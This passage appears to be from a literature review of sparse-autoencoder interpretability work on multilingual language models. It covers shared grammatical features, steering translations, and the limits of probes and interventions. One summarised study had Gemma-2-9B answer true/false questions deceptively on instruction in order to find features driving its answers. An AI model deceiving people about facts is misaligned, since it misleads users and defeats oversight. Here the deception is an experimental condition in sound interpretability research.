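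Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, used sparse autoencoders to look for grammar that languages share. They studied the middle layer of each of two language models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, in 23 languages. For each language and grammatical concept, they trained a linear probe and found the 32 features that most influenced its prediction. Up to half of these were the same across languages, and one feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. When they removed every feature that at least two languages shared, the probes' accuracy on Llama fell to 61% on average. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it almost as much, to 64%.

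These results only show what the probes depended on, so Brinkmann and colleagues also changed features while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They set one feature for tense, number or gender to a multiple of its normal maximum and used the probes to check whether the translation had changed accordingly. Changing one feature was often enough to produce the intended change, and other grammatical properties rarely changed with it, but for some concepts this often failed. They also noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had no similar effect on the model's output.

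Brinkmann and colleagues applied the change only to the last token at each step of generation, altering the state from which the model predicted the next word. Bau and colleagues had instead altered the stored state of a source word. Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence about how these models generate a translation, but weaker evidence about how they represent the source.

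Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features that align with a probe with those that affect a model's output. They instructed Gemma-2-9B, a language model, to answer deceptively when judging whether factual statements were true or false. They ranked the model's features by how closely each aligned with a probe for truth, and separately by how strongly a small change in each affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would produce less than one.

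They then removed groups of features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features that were on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. But removing the probe-only features changed the probe's own reading more than removing the shared ones did.

This comparison favours the shared features because Tiwari and colleagues selected them partly for their effect on the answer. The gap was also smaller when they ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half (12.2% against 8.5%). Even the probe-only features did much better than random ones. The result supports the narrower claim that the weights of an accurate probe are a poor guide to which features drive the output. When they took into account how active each feature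 was as well as its alignment with the probe, the share of flipped answers rose from 6.1% to 17.6%.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports that in several settings, automatic interpretability scores for features were similar for trained networks and networks with random weights. A high score therefore need not reflect anything the network learned, which is the same problem that random encoders posed for probes.

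Neither Brinkmann and colleagues nor Tiwari and colleagues tested a dedicated translation encoder. The main multilingual comparisons that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss involve general language models and text-embedding models. In one comparison, shifting states by the difference between two languages' averages scored 84.5 for controlling the output language, while a method based on sparse autoencoders scored 42.3, though the two used different layers. This result is a reason to try the simpler method too when applying sparse autoencoders to a translation encoder.

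### Damage, unnatural states and backup routes

All these results carry the risk that an intervention to remove one property also removes part of another, because properties overlap in language. Brinkmann and colleagues found that two grammatical values had 13.9% of their shared-language features in common on average, but singular number and masculine gender had 40.6%. A random-direction control accounts for how much a researcher removes, but random directions are unlikely to contain a closely related property, so the control won't reveal whether removing gender also weakens number.

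A sparse autoencoder adds another kind of damage because its copy of the state is never perfect. Replacing the state with an edited copy changes the output through both the edit and the copying error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the original state and adding only the difference that the edit makes to the copy, as Brinkmann and colleagues did.

The altered state may also never occur in normal use. When Bau and colleagues pushed a number neuron far enough, the translation of "the interested parties" became "Gran útil" ("great useful"), which is singular but nonsense. Brinkmann and colleagues found that extreme values could make a model repeat the same token indefinitely.

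Even a fluent and correct change can come from an unnatural state. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an edit worked by activating a normally dormant route. A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the first coordinate of a state is 1 for singular words and −1 for plural ones, but the decoder ignores it. The second coordinate is always 0, but the decoder would produce a plural if it were ever negative. The singular state is (1, 0) and the plural state is (−1, 0). A researcher now takes the singular state and replaces its component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with that of the plural state:

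$$(0.5, -0.5) + (-0.5, -0.5) = (0, -1)$$

The decoder produces a plural, as predicted. But in ordinary translation neither coordinate has any effect, so the decoder must normally get grammatical number from somewhere else.

The opposite error occurs when the decoder uses a property but can also get it elsewhere. In "Les arbres sont hauts", all four French words mark the plural. If a researcher removes number from the state of "arbres", the decoder may still produce "The trees are tall" by using the other three. Once it has written "trees", it can also choose "are" from its own output. An unchanged translation would show that the decoder can manage without number in that one state, but the decoder may still use that information when it is present. Removing number from all the source states would eliminate most of these alternatives, but it alters more of what the decoder reads, making damage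 to other information more likely.
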